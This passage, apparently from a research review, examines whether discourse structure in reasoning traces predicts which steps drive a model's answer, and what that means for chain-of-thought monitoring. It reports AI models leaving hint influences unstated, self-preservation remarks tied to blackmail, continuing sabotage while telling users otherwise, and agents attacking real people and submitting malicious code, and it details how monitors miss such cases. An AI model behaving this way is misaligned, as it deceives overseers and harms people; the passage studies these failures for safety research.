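Two of the questions show where readers succeed and fail. In the first, the target was "Let me calculate 25% of 16." Most people correctly chose the earlier sentence where the model works out that 16 students remain. The target uses a number from that sentence, and a discourse graph would link them too. In the second, the model has worked out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose the calculation of the discounted price, but the correct choice was the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." When the team deleted that sentence, the model stated the total instead of stopping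 to check.

A model that always picks the most probable token can switch to a different sentence after a tiny change in its probabilities. If "Wait" had a probability of 41% and "Therefore" 40%, almost any edit could reverse their order. No reader could be expected to guess such a reversal, and it may not reflect a large effect, but the test counts it the same as a change from 90% to 10%. The test therefore shows that people can't predict which deletions will alter the next sentence, but not that they can't find the steps with the largest effects. A fairer test of readers would regenerate each target many times and use only large changes in probability.

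### What the type of a step reveals

Some information about a step's importance is visible in the text. In the mathematics traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, plans and expressions of uncertainty have higher counterfactual importance on average than calculations, and a reader can tell a plan from a calculation.

Their resampling data suggest why. When they had the model rewrite a plan, it often produced a different kind of sentence, such as a recalled fact. When it rewrote a calculation, it usually produced another calculation, often with the same meaning. Plans thus tend to occur where the model could easily have done something else. Replacing one could therefore have a large effect on the answer, but the alternatives may all lead to the same answer. Knowing that a sentence is a plan narrows the search but doesn't identify which plans matter.

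These averages also aren't evidence that discourse structure helps find these steps, because they use only the type of each sentence and not the links between sentences. A graph that ranks plans highly may do well just because it contains type labels. A ranking based on the links has to beat one based on type alone to show that the links are useful.

### Relations inside the network

Another line of work looks for discourse relations in a model's activations. If a model represents how its sentences relate to each other, it might use that structure to reach an answer.

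Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, gave GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, the start of a sentence and two possible endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". For each internal connection, they estimated how the model's choice would change if the connection's activity during the "but" version were replaced by its activity from the "so" version. For most of the 13 relations they tested, about 0.2% of the connections recovered roughly 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending. A set of connections known to handle an unrelated language task recovered only about 50%. The connections found using PDTB relations also worked on examples from RST and SDRT, which suggests that the model processes the relations in all three frameworks in a similar way.

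In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) studied two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning." Other sentences reversed the usual pattern, as in "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team," so the models couldn't simply pair "so" with "able". Swapping Llama's activations at "so" or "yet" could reverse its choice, but only in the early and middle layers. At the last word of the prompt, swaps began to reverse the choice at around layer 15 of 32. The network seems to encode the relation at the connective first, then use it in later layers to choose a word.

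Both experiments show that a connective has a causal effect on the words that follow it. This is useful because "so" and "but" are common in traces. However, the effects are within a single short sentence, and they don't establish whether sentence 12 of a trace affects an answer 60 sentences later. A model also presumably represents the relations in any text it reads, even a newspaper article it was only asked to proofread, so it can represent a relation correctly in text that makes no difference to the answer.

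Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, come closer to studying reasoning. They used logic puzzles whose proofs form a known graph, with facts and rules at the start and the answer at the end. They gave Qwen3-14B the facts and rules, followed by one statement from the proof, and recorded the activations at that statement. Simple probes could estimate from these activations how far along the proof the statement came and which other statements it was directly connected to. The estimates were much worse when the model saw the statement without the facts and rules, so the probes weren't relying only on its wording.

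They also tried changing this internal structure in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Partway through a trace, they adjusted the activations to move the probes' estimates closer to the true proof, then let the model continue. They tested 121 puzzles the model had originally got wrong, with three attempts at each. Without the adjustment, 47 of the 363 attempts succeeded. One adjustment raised this to 63 and three raised it to 73. Results on puzzles the model had originally solved hardly changed.

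This is the best evidence so far that a graph of reasoning inside the model affects its answers, but the increase from 47 to 63 could be chance. The adjustment is also calculated from the correct proof, so it may work by giving the model hints about the solution. Steering the model equally strongly towards a scrambled graph would help rule that out. The most important limitation for this section is that the graph describes the puzzle's proof, whereas a discourse graph describes what the model wrote, including its false starts. Zhong and colleagues also do not rank the steps of a trace or test whether the most connected ones matter most.

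Their results offer another explanation for the mismatch in *ReasoningFlow*. If probes can recover a proof's structure from activations, the network may contain more of that structure than attention suppression can detect.

### Why reading and intervening disagree

Even a perfect parse and a perfect resampling experiment would sometimes disagree, and the 66666 trace contains most of the reasons.

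Some steps are necessary but predetermined. Sentences 23 to 32 multiply out the powers of 16 and add them up to get 419,430. Any graph of logical support must include these sentences, since the number has no other source at that point in the trace. But the result is nearly certain once the sum is written out in sentence 19, so resampling assigns them very little importance.

The trace then repeats the whole sum in sentences 50 to 58, where the model would have had a good chance of catching an error in sentence 29. A graph can show that the two calculations agree, but a rule that counts paths or edges ranks them higher for being connected, even though their agreement suggests that changing either one would have little effect on the answer.

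A chain of thought can also repeat an idea. The claim that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits appears in sentences 8, 11, 42, 64 and 68. If the model had written something else at sentence 8, it would probably still have reached 20 bits a line or two later, because the rule of thumb behind the claim is in sentence 2 and the multiplication is a natural step given the question. But an annotator would normally trace the later versions back to sentence 8, which makes it look important.

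Sentence 13 shows the opposite pattern. It has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace but ties for last under Marcu's promotion rule. A summary can leave out a plan once the model has carried it out, because the reader no longer needs it.

Some effects have no counterpart in a discourse graph because they make a later sentence less likely. In the trace about page numbers that Bogdan and colleagues studied, sentence 39 adds up the 4s and makes the recheck in sentence 83 less likely, probably because a confident total makes a recount seem unnecessary. An annotator could still reasonably draw a verify edge from sentence 39 to sentence 83, since sentence 83 questions part of sentence 39. That edge would describe the text fairly but give the wrong idea of sentence 39's causal effect.

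The last and most fundamental reason is that a parse depends only on the text, while a step's importance also depends on what the model would have written instead. Sentence 13 matters because many of its alternatives fail. Suppose a stronger model wrote the same trace, but would have found the leading zero whatever it wrote at that point. The parse would be identical, but sentence 13 would have almost no importance. Even a perfectly accurate parser can't distinguish these two cases using the trace alone. It can at most learn which kinds of step tend to matter for a given model on a given kind of problem.

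### What a fair test would involve

How well a parse could find the steps that drive the answer is still unknown. None of the studies cited so far compares the nuclei of an RST tree with resampling scores. Bogdan and colleagues came close, since they collected GPT-4o's dependency lists and resampling scores for the same sentences, but they don't report a comparison of the two.

A fair test would rank the steps of each trace twice, once from the parse and once from interventions, and compare the rankings:

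1. Choose traces from several kinds of problem, and leave out the steps after the answer has settled.
2. Sample 200 rollouts at each position, split them at random into two sets of 100, and calculate the importance of every step separately in each set.
3. Have two annotators or parsers analyse each trace without seeing those scores. Convert their analyses into rankings with a rule chosen in advance, such as the promotion score or the number of paths to the answer.
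4. Rank the same steps by position, by length and by type. For the last ranking, use the average importance of each type in other traces.
5. Calculate the correlation between each ranking and the importance scores within each trace, then average over traces.

The two sets of rollouts show how much of the importance score is noise. If they disagree about which steps matter, no parse can agree with both. The correlation *r* between the two halves underestimates the reliability of the full set, because each half has fewer rollouts, and the standard correction is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The highest correlation we should expect between the parse and the importance scores is then:

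Ceiling = √(reliability of the importance scores × reliability of the parse ranking)

The test needs to use the signed difference in the probability of a right answer instead of KL divergence. As explained earlier, KL divergence tends to be too high when a step has few usable replacements. Those steps would score too high in both halves, so the halves would agree because of the bias. The signed difference avoids most of this bias, and the test can then rank steps by the size of the average difference across both halves.

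Here is an invented example. Suppose that the two halves correlate at 0.50, which gives a reliability of 0.67 for all 200 rollouts. The two annotators' rankings correlate at 0.80, so the average of their rankings has a reliability of 0.89. The ceiling is √(0.67 × 0.89), or about 0.77. The rankings then do as follows:

| Ranking | Correlation with importance |
|---|---|
| Parse | 0.35 |
| Position | 0.25 |
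| Length | 0.10 |
| Type | 0.32 |
| Position, length and type combined | 0.40 |

Taken alone, the parse looks fairly good. It beats each simple ranking and reaches 45% of the ceiling. But suppose it also correlates at 0.55 with the combined ranking, because it tends to favour early steps and plans. The correlation that remains after taking the combined ranking into account is:

(0.35 − 0.40 × 0.55) / √[(1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.55²)] ≈ 0.17

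Adding the parse to the other three features would raise their correlation from 0.40 to only 0.43. In this example, discourse structure contains some information about importance, but much simpler features provide most of it. If the correlation rose to 0.60 instead, the parse would be worth producing.

To test whether the links contribute anything, the researchers could also shuffle which nodes the edges connect, while keeping every node's type and every edge's length. If the shuffled graphs rank steps as well as the real ones, the ranking depends on distance and type, as the nearest-node result in *ReasoningFlow* suggests.

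For RST trees, the test might find a negative correlation, since the promotion rule ranks results highly and resampling tends to give higher scores to the plans that lead to them. A consistent negative correlation would still be useful, because the ranking could be reversed. The parsers should also be run on some traces only up to each step, because a parse of the finished trace can depend on the ending to identify the central steps. That is fine for explaining an answer afterwards, but the ending isn't available while the model is still writing.

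The main obstacle is the number of tokens the rollouts require. Each trace would take 60 million, twice the earlier estimate for 100 rollouts per position, so 40 traces would take about 2.4 billion. A smaller version could use the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues already have for each sentence of 20 traces, and splitting these into halves of 50 would need no new sampling. They report split-half reliability for attention heads, but not for the importance of steps. Twenty traces from ten problems are too few to settle the question, but they would give a first estimate of the ceiling. If the two halves barely agreed, even an excellent parse would appear to fail, so the larger study would need to add rollouts before trying to improve the parser.

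## What the findings mean for faithfulness and monitoring

Safety researchers already read traces to find out what models are about to do, although nobody can yet say reliably which steps drive the answer. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and about a dozen other organisations argue for this practice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They describe an automated monitor, such as a second language model, that reads a trace and flags signs of harmful intent. Developers can then block the response, replace it or investigate it.

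### What the case for monitoring assumes

The main version of the argument rests on five premises, and only one of them needs the written steps to be causes.

| Premise | Must written steps affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| The most serious harms require extended reasoning | No |
| A model can't reason at length without writing some of it down | Yes |
| A reader can understand what it writes | No |
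| The text includes whatever would reveal the harm | No |
| The monitor notices, early enough for someone to act | No |

The second premise is that a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the text. This follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers, which limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence. To perform more, it has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the bottom layer as input.

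This premise requires only that the trace as a whole matters, so it is consistent with the finding that deleting a single step rarely changes the answer.

The first and fourth premises are less secure. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage and similar harms probably require planning, but they leave open whether all serious harms do. They also acknowledge that a trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

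A second version of the argument holds even if none of the steps are causal. Models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't have to, and Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A monitor can catch these remarks whether or not they influence what the model does next. But this tendency can disappear with a change in training, unlike a limit on what the network can compute without writing. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on the tendency and how much on the limit.

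They also suggest checking a monitor by seeing whether the words it treats as important stand out when researchers look inside the network. A good monitor could easily fail that check, because attention suppression agrees only weakly with resampling and poorly predicts the links in discourse graphs.

### How a hint gets into the reasoning

A load-bearing step can still be misleading about where the answer came from. In the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, the model's written reasons pushed it towards a wrong option but didn't mention the hint that had prompted them.

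The team asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong option at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace that chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They added the trace's first sentence to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

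The more of the trace the researchers moved, the more often the model chose the hinted option. Usually the increase was gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in traces written with a hint, which suggests the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the model does work towards an answer, but the hint biases many small decisions along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. The rival view is that the model settles on the hinted option at the start and then writes a justification for it.

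The gradual rise doesn't separate these explanations well. A text written to justify option B would also become more persuasive as it went on, and its writer would have little reason to say "Wait". The team also selected traces that ended in the hinted option, so the curves had to rise at some point. They could have used traces that reached the same wrong option without a hint as a control. If those traces produced the same curve, we could learn little from its shape about how hints work.

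Macar and colleagues also argue that a model that simply adopted the hint and then defended it should be easy to sway, yet hints of this kind fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. But that figure covers hints in general, and the 40 questions were ones on which the hint had worked. A more direct test would show the model the hint and make it answer before it writes any reasoning. If it already chose the hinted option nearly every time, the trace would probably be a justification.

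### Traces the model needed that still leave something out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using details of a case instead of hints. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from 22 facts about a patient. The team removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it to measure how often the model gave the right diagnosis.

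Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 right answers then depended on that fact. In general, the smallest share of right answers that the fact must have influenced is:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

p₁ is the rate of right answers with the fact, and p₀ is the rate without it. If R is 20% but only 1% of the traces behind right answers use the patient's sex as a reason, most of its influence goes unreported. Bürger and colleagues divide the 1% by the 20% to get a monitorability score of 0.05. Any score of 1 or more counts as the maximum.

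To exclude justifications written after the fact, the researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing a trace. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of right answers, and a field about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either fact as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. The model can't have settled on these answers before it began to write, though it could have settled on them partway through.

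To test that possibility, the team took traces written without the fact and found the first point after which the model's immediate answer no longer changed. They then inserted the fact into the prompt, held the reasoning up to that point and its activations fixed, and made the model answer. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which is stronger evidence for nudging than the gradual curves are.

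These results show that even a necessary trace can omit an influence on the answer. But a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without the model ever having to think about it at length, whereas a plan to sabotage a project probably takes several steps. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of necessity:

| Level | What the model needs the trace for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing |
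| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for |
| 3 | Many consecutive steps of computation devoted mainly to that property |

They found failures at the first three levels and expect traces to become monitorable at the last level if it involves enough steps. The results of MonitorBench, a set of monitoring tests, are consistent with this. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the reasoning.

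The failures also involve harmless tasks, models of at most 31 billion parameters, and facts that may change only one answer in ten. Bürger and colleagues assume that a good trace should mention a fact with that much influence. That standard is reasonable for explaining a diagnosis, but a monitor could miss such influences and still detect sabotage.

### Bias across many résumés

If an influence is spread over many small decisions, comparing many traces may reveal it even though no single trace does. Macar and colleagues compared traces from Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, and changed only the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters of similar meaning and used resampling to measure how each cluster changed the chance of an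 interview. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified, for example, tended to lower that chance.

Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men. The correlation between a cluster's effect and the difference in how often it appeared was 0.25, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004) but explains only about 6% of the variation.

The team also reports a much larger figure from a regression on the model's original decisions, in which the presence or absence of sentence clusters accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender. The regression did not use resampling, so it can't separate sentences that lead to a decision from sentences that merely announce it. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" would appear to explain a rejection almost perfectly, even though it has hardly any effect. If the clusters included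 such sentences, 77.5% overstates how much of the bias passes through the written reasons. The result was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

The study still suggests a practical way to look for bias. An auditor who reads one rejection can't tell whether "overqualified" was a fair judgment. But if the word appears more often when only the name has changed, and resampling shows that it lowers the chance of an interview, the auditor has found one way the bias affects the decision.

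### Steps that inform a reader without changing the answer

"Therefore, the answer is no" also illustrates the reverse case, because it predicts the model's decision almost perfectly, which is enough for monitoring. The same applies to text written after the model has settled on an answer, which Li, Yang and colleagues found to be common. The self-preservation statements that had little effect on blackmail could also be useful warnings if they appear less often in traces that don't lead to blackmail.

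*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines a model as monitorable if a monitor can accurately predict a chosen property of its actions, whether or not the trace reflects how the model reached them. Monitorability under this definition also depends on the monitor, so a perfectly faithful trace in French is not monitorable by a monitor that can't read French.

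Their score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it passes. Suppose a remark appears in 90% of traces that lead to sabotage and 5% of those that don't. A monitor that flags every trace containing the remark scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, even if deleting it never changes what the model does. Flagging at random would score 0.25 at best.

Guan and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models they tested are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors given only the trace did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes make a system easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computation. The team has since released most of its test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability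 Evaluations* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude models the record of a task in which sabotage was already under way and let them continue. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with the sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning conflicted with what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. Monitoring only the output could easily miss such cases, while monitoring the trace could catch them without establishing whether the incriminating sentences had caused anything.

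Discourse labels could supply signals of this kind as well. In the graphs from *ReasoningFlow*, three reasoning models' comments on their own earlier steps tended to match the quality of those steps on mathematics and science problems:

| Comment on the step | Share of steps that were correct |
|---|---|
| Positive | 78.1% |
| Uncertain | 66.2% |
| Negative | 45.6% |

The language model that judged each step saw only earlier parts of the trace, so it can't have copied its verdict from the comment. But the model that labelled the comments also saw the steps, and may have been more likely to label an ambiguous "Hmm" as negative after an obvious mistake.

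The differences are large enough to help a monitor choose which steps to check, but not large enough to replace checking. Almost half the steps with negative comments were correct, and more than a fifth of those with positive comments were wrong.

A monitor shouldn't assume that a step was wrong because the model corrected it. Models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and final answers about six times. When a check led to an explicit correction, 84% of the new steps were judged correct, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. Corrections therefore helped on average, but most of the replaced steps had been judged correct too. Some of those judgments were probably mistaken, and a step can also follow correctly from a false premise.

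This doesn't show that the comments affect the answer, because Lee and colleagues didn't remove or replace any of them. But expressions of uncertainty scored highly in the resampling experiments, so some may be both signals and causes.

### A dilemma about easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu found that errors spread more often on harder tasks, and they are pessimistic about monitoring as a result. They argue that on easy tasks the trace is uninformative to a monitor because the answer doesn't depend on it. On hard tasks the answer does depend on the trace, but an error may already have caused damage by the time a monitor reacts.

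The first half doesn't follow from the experiment. If a model ignores an inserted error, its answer didn't depend on the inserted text, but the text it originally wrote may still have been informative. A model that can add 5 and 3 without any working might write "8" and then answer 8. If a researcher changes the written number to 12, the model will probably still answer 8, even though the original step correctly predicted the answer. The same computation could have produced both the step and the answer. Jia and Mu partly accept this, writing that ignoring an error is consistent with faithful reasoning.

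Researchers should test whether a trace carries a signal by comparing a monitor that reads the original trace with one that sees only the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a misleading appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace added nothing in that test.

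Easy tasks pose a problem for monitoring because nothing forces the model to write down what influenced it. Monitoring then depends on the model's tendency to write it down anyway, as in the second version of the argument.

On hard tasks, timing is less of an obstacle to monitoring than Jia and Mu suggest. They argue that a monitor has the least time to intervene where errors spread most, but in their data these errors seem to leave more text for it to read. Errors inserted a quarter of the way through a trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors inserted three-quarters of the way through. The rate was 41.0% when nine or more steps remained and 19.7% when only one or two did. A developer can also hold back the answer until the monitor has read the whole trace. This is harder with agents, which may send an email or run a program between stretches of reasoning,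 so the monitor would have to approve each risky action first.

A monitor also has to recognise the error, which may be harder. Li, Ma and colleagues had models analyse code for security flaws and used a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the results. The jury received the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it accepted the claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. The claim is false because all the functions involved stop at the first null character.

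The jury often chose "partially correct" instead, so a monitor that also flagged those cases would have caught more errors. Two human experts agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the analyses were hard to grade. Still, the monitor may miss a load-bearing error that is visible in the trace.

### What each method can do in practice

A parse or a probe is most useful for choosing which passages to examine. Resampling can then test whether those passages affected the outcome.

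| Method | Use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse parse or graph | Find plans, doubts and corrections to review | The full text of the trace |
| Probe | Flag steps while the model is writing | The network's activations and labelled examples |
| Resampling | Test a passage after an incident | The ability to continue a partial trace |
| Comparing runs with different prompts | Find influences that the trace omits | The ability to run the model many times |

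If an investigator first selects ten separate sentences to test, running 100 rollouts before each and 100 after it takes about 4 million tokens for an average trace. Testing every sentence takes 30 million. The investigator should also test a few randomly chosen sentences, because a parse can rank a decisive plan last, as it did with sentence 13 of the 66666 trace. If the random sentences matter as much as the selected ones, the selection isn't helping.

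Comparing prompts takes a lot of computing. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors for their experiments, which is one reason they studied relatively small models. There are also ways to assess whole traces with less computing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate a trace's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Developers could use these ratings to notice when traces are becoming harder to read, but the ratings don't test whether the text affects the answer.

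Closed models are also harder to study this way, because resampling requires the model's raw reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google displays the full text in one of its consoles, but returns only a cryptographic signature to programs that use the model. Anthropic offers a mode that returns raw reasoning, but that isn't enough for resampling if the service won't accept an edited or shortened version as the model's own. Summaries are a poor substitute even for a monitor that only reads the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that they may remove sentences that hedge, backtrack or self-correct, which are among the most useful to a monitor and often the most important under resampling.

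Without that access, outsiders can still change the prompt and compare many complete runs. AISI did something similar after an incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a cybersecurity test with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. For an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

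That replay tested what the model knew but didn't show which of its reasoning steps mattered. To find the sentences that led to the attack, investigators would have to cut the original trace at different points and let the model continue with a simulated internet. The simulation would need to be convincing, because newer Claude models in AISI's replays more often said they were being tested.

The same investigation suggests that simply asking a model to explain itself can be misleading. Mythos 5 often said that attacking would be harmful when AISI asked it separately, but it attacked anyway. Guan and colleagues, however, found that monitors improved when they could read a model's reasoning in response to follow-up questions. Such answers can give investigators leads, but they come from a new trace written after the event, so they may not describe what happened in the original one.

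No parse, probe or resampling test can establish that a model is honest. A parse shows how statements relate, whether or not they are true. A probe can only predict the labels it learned from, and resampling can show that a false reason was persuasive. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore propose that every claim about oversight should specify which link it depends on and whether anyone has tested that link. In their example, a university wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. Their authority experiment would justify using a monitor to flag similar cases, but it would not justify showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.
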